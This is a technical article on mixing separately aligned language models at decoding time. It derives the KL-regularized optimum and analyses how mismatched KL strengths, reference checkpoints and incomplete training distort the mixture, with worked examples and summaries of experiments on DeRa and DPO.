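# Mixing separately aligned language models when their training does not match: different starting checkpoints, different KL strengths and imperfect training

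## What mixing separately aligned models assumes

After a language model's first training, developers usually train it further to make its answers more helpful, less harmful or better in some other respect. This step is called alignment. Users want these qualities in different proportions, and nobody can train a separate model for every proportion. Developers can instead train one model for each objective and combine the models at decoding time, while they write an answer. Each model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or fragments of words), and a weighted product of those probabilities determines which token comes next. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) named this procedure multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*.

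Mixing takes less training than retraining for each weighting, because a developer needs only one model per objective and there are rarely more than a handful of objectives. However, several models have to run at once, and *Merge and Guide* (2025) lists the extra time and memory as a drawback. Shi and colleagues prove that the weighted product is the best possible policy for the weighted objective. Their proof depends on how the component models (the ones that go into the mix) were trained, and real models do not meet its conditions exactly.

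### The objective and its optimum

Given a prompt x, a language model π defines a distribution over complete responses y. It produces only next-token probabilities, but their product along a response gives the probability of the whole:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_n|x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

A reward function r(x, y) scores each response by how well it serves some objective. In practice, the reward usually comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which developers train on human judgements about pairs of responses.

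Maximizing the reward alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the unconstrained optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and that this happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A learned reward adds a second danger, reward hacking: a large model can quickly find shortcuts that raise its score while its true quality falls, as *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model ρ. This is the checkpoint, or saved model, from which alignment training starts, and it is typically the product of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning training on example answers. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

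KL(π‖ρ) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π favours responses to which ρ gives little probability. For each prompt, the full objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖ρ),

with y drawn from π. The coefficient β is the KL strength. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe what goes wrong at either end: a large β leaves the model close to where it started, and a small one invites reward hacking and a loss of coherence.

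This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over π, so they fit into one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(x), and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

p(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖p).

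The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = p, so p is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that act over many steps. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with ρ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and p as the posterior. Compared with the reference model, p gives more weight to high-reward responses, and a smaller β strengthens this effect.

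For mixing, the useful form is the logarithm:

log p(y|x) − log ρ(y|x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The left side is the log-ratio. For an ideal component, it equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Anyone who has the component and its reference model can therefore compute the reward, up to that constant, without the reward model.

### How PPO and DPO try to reach it

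Nobody computes p directly, because Z(x) requires summing over every possible response. Training instead searches the distributions that a given network can produce. By the last formula for J, the best of these is the one closest to p in KL divergence. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the same equivalence for a much narrower family of models.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than a learned value function predicted. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, implementations usually give the reward at the end of the response and subtract a KL penalty at each token, equal to β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the model and the reference model ρ. PPO also uses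 a separate restraint called clipping, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which removes the incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. Clipping ties each update to a recent version of the model, whereas the reference model is usually a frozen copy of the starting point, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes. A PPO run with clipping but with β = 0 can therefore drift far from ρ over many small updates.

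Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the reward model and with sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the optimum around, so that the reward becomes β times the log-ratio plus β log Z(x). Their data consist of pairs in which people preferred a response y_w to another response y_l. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of such choices, makes the probability of that preference σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters here, so Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss in terms of the model itself:

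L(π) = −E log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/ρ(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/ρ(y_l|x)] )

DPO has no separate KL term, because its loss already includes the reference model ρ and β. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model that generated the preference data as ρ when they have it. Otherwise, they train a substitute on the preferred responses. A DPO model's reference can therefore be a checkpoint made just for that run.

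### From ideal components to the plain mixture

Suppose a user gives objective i the preference weight w_i, with weights that sum to one, and so wants the reward r_w = Σ_i w_i r_i. The direct route is to train a new model on r_w. With ideal components already in hand, this is unnecessary. Each of them satisfies

log p_i = log ρ_i + r_i/β_i − log Z_i.

This line already needs **a penalty that exists**: with β_i = 0 the middle term has no meaning. Now multiply each line by its weight and add them up:

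Σ_i w_i log p_i = Σ_i w_i log ρ_i + Σ_i (w_i/β_i) r_i − Σ_i w_i log Z_i

If the components have **a shared reference**, the first sum on the right is simply log ρ, because the weights sum to one. If they have **a shared KL strength**, the second sum is r_w/β. The third is a constant for each prompt and drops out when the result is normalized. What is left is

∏_i p_i(y|x)^{w_i} ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r_w(x, y)/β),

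and the right side is the optimum for r_w under the same reference and the same β. The last step puts the trained models π_i in place of the ideal p_i, which requires that training reached **the exact optimum**. The outcome is the plain mixture, ∏_i π_i^{w_i} after normalization.

The product form is specific to the penalty above, so it is the right form for PPO and DPO as usually implemented, which use that penalty. Shi and colleagues derive decoding rules for a family of divergences, and for the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, the rule is a weighted harmonic mean.

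The final formula no longer contains the reference model. Liu and colleagues derive the general case, in which the reward coefficients may have any sum Λ and the formula includes a factor ρ^{1−Λ}. When Λ = 1, this factor equals 1, so the reference model doesn't need to be loaded. This saves memory, but because the decoder never uses ρ or β, it can mix badly mismatched models without raising an error.

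MOD applies the product one token at a time. After the prompt x and the text so far, y_{<t}, it selects the token s that maximizes

∏_i π_i(y_{<t}, s | x)^{w_i}.

The text so far contributes the same factor for every candidate token, so a greedy choice of s depends only on the weighted sum of next-token log-probabilities. This is equivalent to using a weighted average of the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The models may differ in size, but they need the same tokenizer because otherwise their lists of tokens do not match.

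Greedy selection returns a single response, whereas the derivation concerns a distribution. Shi and colleagues therefore restate the goal as finding the response most probable under ρ among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. The response with the largest product solves this for a suitable threshold, since any rival with a higher reference probability and at least as much reward would have a larger product. Multiplying the models' probabilities token by token only approximates multiplying them for whole responses, sometimes poorly. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-2's continuations of "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Whole-response products correlated at 0.958 with GPT-2's probabilities for a prompt that asked for both, compared with only 0.090 for token-level products.

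### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and β = 1. The first objective rewards only A, with r_1 = (2, 0, 0), and the second rewards only B, with r_2 = (0, 2, 0).

For the first component, exp(r_1) is (7.389, 1, 1). Because the reference is uniform, dividing by the sum gives p_1 ≈ (0.787, 0.107, 0.107). Its expected reward is 1.574 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.433, so its objective value is 1.141. A model that always answered A would get the full reward of 2 but have a KL penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.099, for a lower objective value of 0.901. By symmetry, the second component is p_2 ≈ (0.107, 0.787, 0.107).

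With equal weights, the plain mixture takes the square root of the product of the two components' probabilities. This gives about 0.290 for A, 0.290 for B and 0.107 for C, which normalize to (0.422, 0.422, 0.155). Optimizing the averaged reward r_w = (1, 1, 0) directly gives the same result, since its exponentials (2.718, 2.718, 1) also normalize to (0.422, 0.422, 0.155). Averaging the two components' probabilities, the more obvious way to combine them, gives (0.447, 0.447, 0.107), which assigns C less probability than the optimum does.

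Without the penalty, the first component would be (1, 0, 0) and the second (0, 1, 0). Their product would be zero everywhere, so it could not be normalized.

### Which real models break the assumptions

A plain mixture of unsuitable models is still a compromise between them. Chan and colleagues show that this mixture, a weighted product, is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to its components, whatever those components are. However, it is no longer guaranteed to maximize the weighted reward.

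The shared reference is the easiest assumption to satisfy when a single team trains all the models. For each of their PPO tasks, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters and started every component model from it. They also mixed two 13-billion-parameter DPO models from the TÜLU 2 family with CodeTÜLU 2, a 7-billion-parameter coding model. These three cannot all have started from the same checkpoint because their sizes differ.

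Models trained with different KL strengths can get similar test results. Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model, was trained using DPO with β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues retrained it with β = 0.2 and found that its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, hardly changed. The two versions also share a reference and a method, so someone who compared only their scores could take them for interchangeable components. But the formula scales their rewards differently, by a factor of two.

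No trained model meets the assumption of an exact optimum. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) states that PPO and related methods only estimate the objective and its gradient, and Korbak and colleagues add that the network's architecture may be unable to represent p. Developers also stop training early. Shi and colleagues ran PPO for 100 batches, and in one DPO experiment they deliberately stopped after three epochs (passes through the data) to test how well mixing works with incompletely trained models. They also prove a bound on how much imperfect training can degrade the mixture.

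Some models are trained without a KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics problems whose developers removed the KL term and kept no reference model, because their two H100 processors did not have enough memory for both models. Shi and colleagues use a small example with four possible responses to show why this matters for mixing. The first response scores 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, and the second does the reverse. One of the remaining two scores 0 on both objectives, and the other scores 1/2 on both. Without a penalty, the component trained on the first objective always gives the first response, and the component trained on the second always gives the second. The response that scores 1/2 on both objectives has the highest average reward, but the components are the same whether it is the third or the fourth, so no method that uses only the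 components and the reference can reliably find it.

Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, such as CodeTÜLU 2, also lack an explicit KL penalty. Shi and colleagues apply the theory to them by assuming that fine-tuning implicitly optimized some reward, with the pretrained model as the reference. This assumption is hard to refute. If both models give every response some probability, then for any positive β, the reward can be defined as β times the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the pretrained model's, which makes the assumption true. The assumption also offers little guidance, because the free choice of β makes the scale of the reward arbitrary. A preference weight of one half on "coding" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses β.

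## Components trained with different KL strengths

The guarantee for the plain mixture requires all components to share the same β, as *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) also notes, but in practice their values often differ. A developer may want a strong KL penalty for a reward that is easy to exploit and a weak one elsewhere, and a downloaded model comes with whatever β its developers chose. If everything else is ideal, the effect of mixing components with different β values can be calculated exactly.

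### What the plain mixture optimizes instead

Suppose that all components share the reference ρ and reach their exact optima, but component i has its own KL strength β_i. The weighted sum of log-probabilities is then log ρ + Σ_i (w_i/β_i) r_i plus a constant, so the plain mixture is proportional to

ρ(y|x) exp( Σ_i (w_i/β_i) r_i(x, y) ).

This is still the optimum of a KL-regularized objective, though not of the one the user asked for. Define

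β_eff = 1 / Σ_j (w_j/β_j)  and  v_i = (w_i/β_i) / Σ_j (w_j/β_j).

The v_i sum to one, and the exponent equals Σ_i v_i r_i / β_eff. The plain mixture is therefore exactly right for a user with preference weights v_i and KL strength β_eff. We call these the mixture's effective preference weights and effective KL strength.

With two components, v_1/v_2 = (w_1/w_2)(β_2/β_1), so halving one component's β doubles its weight relative to the other. A weaker penalty lets training move a component further from ρ, so its log-probabilities vary more across responses. In a weighted sum, the term that varies most has the most influence on the ranking.

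The three-response example from the previous section shows the size of the effect. The reference is uniform over A, B and C, the rewards are r_1 = (2, 0, 0) and r_2 = (0, 2, 0), and the user wants equal weights. With β_1 = 0.5 and β_2 = 2, the first component is (0.965, 0.018, 0.018) and the second is (0.212, 0.576, 0.212). The ratios w_i/β_i are 1 and 0.25, which gives effective weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and an effective KL strength of 0.8. The plain mixture is about (0.736, 0.164, 0.100), so A is more than four times as likely as B, although the user values them equally.

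The average reward does not reveal the problem. Under equal weights, the plain mixture has an expected reward of 0.900, higher than the true optimum's 0.845 at β = 1. It achieves this by moving much further from the reference (a KL divergence of 0.347 instead of 0.081) and by favoring one objective at the other's expense.

A sweep over the preference weights can hide the mismatch too. Shi and colleagues evaluate mixtures by varying w_1 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and plotting the two rewards against each other. With mismatched components, the two ends of the curve stay in place, because each is a single component, and every point between them is still optimal for some weighting. But between the ends, each requested weighting produces a point that is optimal for a different weighting. In the example, a user would have to request w_1 = 0.2 to get an even balance.

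### Correcting the exponents

To restore the requested weights, a developer first has to choose a target KL strength β, since the components no longer supply a common one. The desired distribution is ρ exp(Σ_i w_i r_i/β). For an ideal component, r_i equals β_i (log p_i − log ρ) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this gives

log p = log ρ + Σ_i (w_i β_i/β)(log p_i − log ρ) + constant.

The corrected mixture is therefore

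p ∝ ρ^{1 − Σ a_i} ∏_i p_i^{a_i},  with a_i = w_i β_i/β.

At each token, the decoder multiplies each component's logits by a_i and the reference model's logits by 1 − Σ a_i, then adds the results. It must therefore run one more model than a plain mixture does.

The correction avoids the reference model only when the target KL strength is β = Σ_i w_i β_i, because the exponents on the components then sum to one and the reference drops out. In that case, the correction only changes the component weights from w_i to w_i β_i / Σ_j w_j β_j, which requires no extra computation. However, this β depends on the weights, so it changes from one component's value to the other's as a user moves between the two objectives. Keeping β fixed for all users requires the reference model.

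In the example, a target of β = 1 gives the components exponents of 0.25 and 1 and the reference an exponent of −0.25. This restores the distribution (0.422, 0.422, 0.155). The reference-free version has β = 1.25 and component exponents of 0.2 and 0.8.

| Mixture | Exponents on π_1, π_2, ρ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected r_1, r_2 | KL from ρ | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.736, 0.164, 0.100 | 1.472, 0.328 | 0.347 | 0.554 |
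| Corrected, β = 1 | 0.25, 1, −0.25 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.845, 0.845 | 0.081 | 0.763 |
| Corrected, no reference | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.408, 0.408, 0.183 | 0.817, 0.817 | 0.056 | 0.761 |

The last column is the expected weighted reward minus the KL divergence, which is the user's objective when β = 1. The plain mixture loses more than a quarter of the attainable value, while the reference-free correction loses almost none, even though its KL strength is 25% too high. In this example, getting the balance right matters far more than matching the target strength.

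The uniform reference in the example hides the effect of the exponent −0.25, because a power of a uniform distribution is still uniform. Suppose instead that ρ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The correct result for β = 1 is (0.322, 0.322, 0.356). Applying the exponents 0.25 and 1 but leaving out the reference gives (0.290, 0.290, 0.421), which puts too much probability on the response that was already most likely under the reference model. This is the reference-free mixture sampled at a temperature of 0.8. It keeps the balance between the objectives, and greedy decoding would choose the same tokens as for the reference-free mixture, but the distribution is too sharp.

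### Why matching β values is not enough

The correction needs the β_i, but the values in the training configurations are comparable only if the rewards use the same scale. The formula for an ideal component contains the reward and the KL strength only as the ratio r_i/β_i, so multiplying both by ten leaves the component unchanged. If one reward model gives scores between 0 and 1 and another between −10 and 10, PPO with β = 0.1 for both allows log-ratios to vary over a range of 10 for the first and 200 for the second. An equal-weight mixture would then follow the second reward almost exclusively. That may be correct if the user's weights refer to raw scores, but few users would mean that.

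DPO has no reward model whose scores could be inspected. Its unit comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the better response. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes the hidden assumption visible. Let annotators choose with probability σ((r_w − r_l)/s), where s measures how noisy their choices are, and let λ be the coefficient on the KL penalty. Substituting the reward of an ideal component, which is λ times its log-ratio plus a constant, gives the DPO loss with

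β = λ/s.

The usual derivation sets s = 1. In general, setting β = 0.1 fixes only this ratio, and the noise in the data then determines the KL coefficient.

This matters when the preference data differ in consistency. Suppose annotators for one objective pick the better response 95% of the time and annotators for another do so 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, an exactly optimal DPO model separates the two responses by a log-ratio difference of log(0.95/0.05)/0.1 ≈ 29 in the first case and log(0.7/0.3)/0.1 ≈ 8.5 in the second. In a plain mixture, the model trained on the more consistent data would count about 3.5 times as much for such pairs. The user should want this if the annotators for the second objective cared less about the difference, but it is an accident of data collection if they were merely careless. One cannot tell from the choice frequencies which explanation is right.

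Kruzhilov also found that β affects how far DPO training moves the model. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −β σ(−βΔ), so β multiplies every update. Training starts from Δ = 0, where the derivative is −β/2. Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, on the HelpSteer3 preference data. The initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% while β varied by a factor of 20. A very small β in theory lets the model move far from ρ, but in practice the model may barely move from where it started.

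At a fixed learning rate, the relation between β and the distance travelled was therefore not monotone. Among four values from 0.0005 to 0.01, the KL divergence per token peaked at β = 0.002, where it reached 0.83, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov explains this with a simple model in which training effectively stops once the size of the derivative falls below some tolerance τ. That happens at

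Δ* = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

if β > 2τ, and immediately otherwise. With τ ≈ 0.0006, the value fitted to these runs, the formula predicts a Δ for β = 0.002 that is about 1.5 times the Δ for β = 0.01. The ideal ratio would be 5. Someone who mixed these two models and corrected for their nominal β values would give the β = 0.01 model five times the exponent when it needed only about 1.5 times, and so would replace one imbalance with the opposite one.

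These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent and β values far below the common 0.1. AdamW, the more usual optimizer, adapts its step sizes and partly masks the effect, although Kruzhilov still saw it with AdamW at very small β. The warning about loss curves applies beyond these settings, because the DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product. Kruzhilov shows runs with nearly identical losses whose KL divergences from the reference differ several-fold, so similar loss curves are no evidence that two components have the same scale. For components not yet trained, Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that has the same optimum but removes β from the step size.

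Some variants of DPO give β a different meaning. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes DPO with β = 5, fifty times the value used for Zephyr-7B, but the loss averages the log-ratio over the tokens of a response instead of summing it. The multiplier on the total log-ratio is therefore 5/50 = 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token one. Such a model has no single β_i in the mixing formula. The same difference in quality produces a larger total log-ratio in long responses than in short ones, so the component's influence on a mixture grows with response length.

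ε-DPO changes β during training. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose it separately for each preference pair. They estimate what the current model would look like if it had been trained with a slightly smaller or slightly larger β, namely β/(1+ε) or β/(1−ε). If the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected response shrinks steadily as β rises, they use the smaller value for that pair. If the gap grows steadily, they use the larger one, and otherwise they leave β alone. After each batch, the average of the chosen values becomes the new starting point. The β in the configuration file of an ε-DPO model is therefore only an initial value, and no number in the file can serve as β_i in the correction.

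Other training methods discard the scale of the reward. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) trained 20 models on different automatically computed rewards, such as formality and vocabulary diversity, to test whether mixtures can predict the result of training on a new reward. It trained one set with DPO on pairs ranked by the reward, which keeps the order of the responses but not the size of the difference. It trained another with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt and usually divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. With such methods, multiplying the reward by ten does not change the training signal.

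As a side effect, even a correctly balanced mixture can end up too close to the reference. Under these recipes, a model retrained on the combined reward moves about as far from ρ as any single component does, but the mixture averages the components' log-ratios, which partly cancel when they are only weakly correlated. The equally weighted average of two uncorrelated log-ratios of equal size is smaller than either one by a factor of √2, and with sixteen the factor is 4. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-ratio by a factor γ that brings its size on sampled responses back to the typical size for one component. At the level of whole responses, this is equivalent to replacing β with β/γ.

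### Measuring the scale from log-ratios

Since configuration files are unreliable, it is better to measure how strongly each component departs from the reference. This takes a set of prompts that resemble the intended use and several responses to each, sampled from ρ. Each component and the reference then score every response, which yields the log-ratios and is much cheaper than generating text. Subtracting the mean log-ratio for each prompt removes the unknown constant log Z_i(x). The standard deviation of what remains, pooled over the prompts, is the spread s_i. For an ideal component,

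s_i = (standard deviation of r_i within prompts) / β_i.

In the three-response example, the spreads are 1.89 and 0.47. Their ratio is 4, which matches β_2/β_1 because the two rewards vary equally.

Dividing each weight by its component's spread, so that a_i is proportional to w_i/s_i, gives exponents that do not require any β_i. In the example, normalizing them to sum to one gives 0.2 and 0.8, the reference-free correction from the table. In general, though, dividing by the spread changes the meaning of the weights, which now apply to rewards measured in standard deviations. Weights of one half then give both objectives the same influence on typical responses. This can amplify noise. On innocuous prompts, for example, nearly all responses are equally harmless, so a harmlessness model has a small spread, and dividing by it would inflate any noise in the model's log-ratios.

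A narrow spread may come from a large β, a reward with small units, noisy annotators, prompts on which the reward hardly varies, or training that stopped early, and the spread alone is not enough to identify which. The cause matters because a large β is harmless once the exponents compensate for it, whereas a large exponent on a barely trained model mostly magnifies its errors. Response length also affects the spread, because log-ratios add up over tokens. Comparing spreads among responses of similar length reduces this problem.

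If the reward functions are available, they can resolve part of the ambiguity. For an ideal component, the centred log-ratios plotted against the centred rewards fall on a straight line with slope 1/β_i. Regressing the log-ratios on the rewards therefore estimates the effective β_i in the units of that reward, including any uniform shortfall from incomplete training. The scatter around the line shows how far the component is from ideal in other ways. Regressing the rewards on the log-ratios instead would bias the estimate of β_i downwards, because training error affects the log-ratios and not the computed rewards.

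Hamidieh and colleagues score sampled responses with the target reward, centre the scores and fit them as a linear combination of the components' centred log-ratios. If the KL strengths are unknown, they don't need to be estimated separately, because the fitted coefficients absorb them. The regression then gives the exponents directly, up to a common factor that sets the overall strength. The method requires a function that computes the target reward. It also requires responses from the region where the mixture will operate, so they sample from the components instead of the reference when the components have moved far from it.

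When responses can't be rescored, reported KL divergences provide a rougher check. For a component that has moved only a little from ρ, KL(p_i‖ρ) is approximately s_i²/2. In the example, the component with β = 2 has a divergence of 0.123, and the approximation gives 0.111. The component with β = 0.5 has a divergence of 0.92, but the approximation gives 1.78, so it fails for strongly trained models.

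### Testing the correction on a single model

The exponent correction assumes that multiplying a real model's log-ratio by a constant has the same effect as training it with a different β. This can be tested directly with one component, by retraining it at the other β and comparing. Liu and colleagues did so for the method they call decoding-time realignment (DeRa). From a model trained with strength β, DeRa approximates one trained with β/λ:

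π_{β/λ} ∝ ρ (π_β/ρ)^λ = ρ^{1−λ} π_β^λ.

This is the corrected mixture for one component, with λ as its exponent. For each token, the decoder combines the two models' logits as λ h_aligned + (1 − λ) h_ref. Values of λ between 0 and 1 interpolate between the reference and the aligned model, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the aligned model. Running both models roughly doubles the time and memory. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues give a formula for several rewards that uses a common β. Setting its coefficients to w_i β_i/β gives the correction derived above.

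In their simplest test, Liu and colleagues used T5-small, a small text-to-text model, to summarize news articles. The reward was 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. They trained one model using PPO with β = 0.1, used DeRa to realign it to other KL strengths, and trained separate models from scratch at those strengths. The realigned and retrained models received similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths. As the KL penalty weakened, both received higher length rewards but wrote worse summaries, so DeRa reproduced the reward hacking as well as the gains.

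A more realistic test used T5-Large, posts from Reddit and a reward model trained on human judgements of summaries. The base model again had β = 0.1, and λ was 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 or 10, equivalent to KL strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. The language model PaLM 2 judged which of two summaries was better for each of 1,000 test posts. Realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even where λ exceeded 1. DeRa indicated that a weaker penalty than the original would improve the summaries, and retraining confirmed this. In a variant with DPO, the performance of realigned and retrained models was again correlated.

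Pairwise accuracy, a stricter measure than win rate, is the share of human-judged pairs for which a model assigns the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. On this measure, realigned and retrained models agreed closely at small λ, but the gap widened as λ rose above 1. Liu and colleagues attribute the widening to extrapolation, but with ideal components the formula is exact at any λ when applied to whole responses. The gap must therefore come from the token-by-token approximation, the original model's training error (which λ multiplies), or the retrained models' failure to reach their own optima. Win rates are less sensitive to such errors because two quite different distributions can produce equally good summaries.

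Text quality may degrade at large λ. Liu and colleagues trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding new claims. In their examples, the text contained invented claims when λ was near zero but not at λ = 2. At λ = 5, the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray fragments.

For Zephyr-7B, they varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The MT-Bench score was near its peak at λ = 1 and almost as high at λ = 0.5, which prompted the retraining with β = 0.2. The original and retrained versions scored similarly on MT-Bench (7.37 and 7.23) but differed sharply on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The original solved 12.7% and the retrained version 30.0%, compared with 36.5% for their shared SFT reference. Testing abilities that alignment tends to erode can therefore reveal a difference in KL strength that a conversation test misses.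 DeRa itself was not tested on GSM8K, so these results do not show whether it would have recovered the lost ability without retraining.

Later results on extrapolation are mixed. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained four models with DPO and applied DeRa with λ = 2, which is equivalent to halving β. The table shows win rates in percent on two chat benchmarks, with the AlpacaEval 2 rates adjusted for response length.

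| Base model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: λ = 2 | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |

The two larger models improved considerably, and the smallest got worse. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed, but its AlpacaEval figures with λ = 2 are identical to those of the smallest model, both with and without the length adjustment, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. The experiment also lacks models retrained at half the original β, so it shows when extrapolation helps but not how accurately it imitates retraining.

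Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for image generators in *DeRaDiff*. They adapted the method to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps, and aligned SDXL at six KL strengths from 500 to 10,000. Starting from the β = 2,000 version, they imitated the other five and compared average scores over 500 prompts. On PickScore, a learned measure of human preference, the error was at most 0.14% for stronger penalties (λ below 1), but 0.78% for β = 1,000 and 1.35% for β = 500.

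These percentages make interpolation look more accurate than it is because the scores barely differ. Across all six retrained models, PickScore ranges from 0.2273 to 0.2314, a difference of about 1.8%, so an error of 1.35% is most of the range. The median error across all 15 interpolations, regardless of starting model, is more informative: it was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. Interpolation also worked from a bad starting point. Manujith and colleagues began with the model trained at β = 500, which showed signs of reward hacking, and recovered images close to those of the model trained at β = 2,000.

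Interpolation thus has better support than extrapolation, which favors choosing a target strength β of at least Σ w_i β_i for the mixture. This keeps all exponents between 0 and 1, while a smaller β makes the reference exponent 1 − Σ a_i negative. If the mixture must depart further from the reference, the experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that moderate extrapolation can work, but the results for small models are a reason to test it first.

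When many users share the same λ, a single model can be trained for that value, so the reference model no longer has to run alongside the aligned one. Zhu and colleagues trained such a model to reproduce the combined logits of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model (the reference) and a further-trained version of it (the aligned model). After 200 training steps with λ = 1.5, the new model solved 41.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 37.5% for the aligned model and 30.0% for the reference. With λ = 10, the score fell to 29.6%. Each other value of λ needs another round of training.

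## Components trained from different starting checkpoints

Changing the components' exponents can correct a mismatch in KL strength because every component was trained from the same reference ρ. When the models come from different teams or differ in size, as in the TÜLU mix, each has its own reference. Changing the exponents is then generally not enough to recover the optimum the user asked for.

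### The reference moves with the weights

Let component i be the exact optimum for its reward r_i under its own reference ρ_i, and let all components share one β. Their plain mixture is then

∏_i p_i^{w_i} ∝ (∏_i ρ_i^{w_i}) exp( Σ_i w_i r_i/β ).

The reward term is correct, but a weighted geometric mean of all the references replaces the single reference. After normalization, this mean is the mixture's anchor, the distribution that remains when every reward is zero.

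If the rewards are zero, each component equals its reference, so changing the weights changes the mixture only because the references differ. For example, let the references give three responses A, B and C the probabilities ρ_1 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and ρ_2 = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). With equal weights, the square roots of the products are 0.346, 0.300 and 0.224, which normalize to about (0.398, 0.345, 0.257). B becomes more likely than under either reference because a geometric mean favors responses on which the references agree. With w_1 = 0.8 the mixture is (0.524, 0.326, 0.150), and with w_1 = 0.2 it is (0.273, 0.329, 0.398). A user who lowers w_1 from 0.8 to 0.2 sees C rise from 15% to 40% and may mistake this for a trade-off between objectives, even though all the rewards are zero.

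The mismatch is equivalent to an extra reward. If the user wanted to stay close to some reference ρ_0, the plain mixture is the optimum for

r_w + β Σ_i w_i log(ρ_i/ρ_0)

instead of r_w. In the example, with ρ_0 = ρ_1, β = 1 and equal weights, the extra term is (−0.55, 0, 0.80), so C gets a bonus of 0.80 merely because the second team's checkpoint wrote it more often. The bonus shrinks in proportion to β, so a weak KL penalty makes the choice of reference matter less compared with the rewards. It also grows with length. If two references differ by 0.05 per token in the log-probability of some style, the difference over 400 tokens is 20. At a weight of one half, this multiplies the odds of a response in that style by e^10, or about 22,000.

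A low probability under one reference can effectively rule out a response. With equal weights, a response with probability 10⁻² under one reference and 10⁻¹² under the other gets 10⁻⁷ before normalization. This can happen simply because one checkpoint never learned a language or format that the other handles well.

A developer who has both references can check how much the difference between them matters before mixing the components. The developer scores the same sampled responses under both references and computes the standard deviation of log ρ_2 − log ρ_1 across the responses to each prompt. If it is small compared with the spreads s_i of the components' log-ratios, the plain mixture will be close to what a shared reference would have given.

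### When the geometric mean is the right anchor

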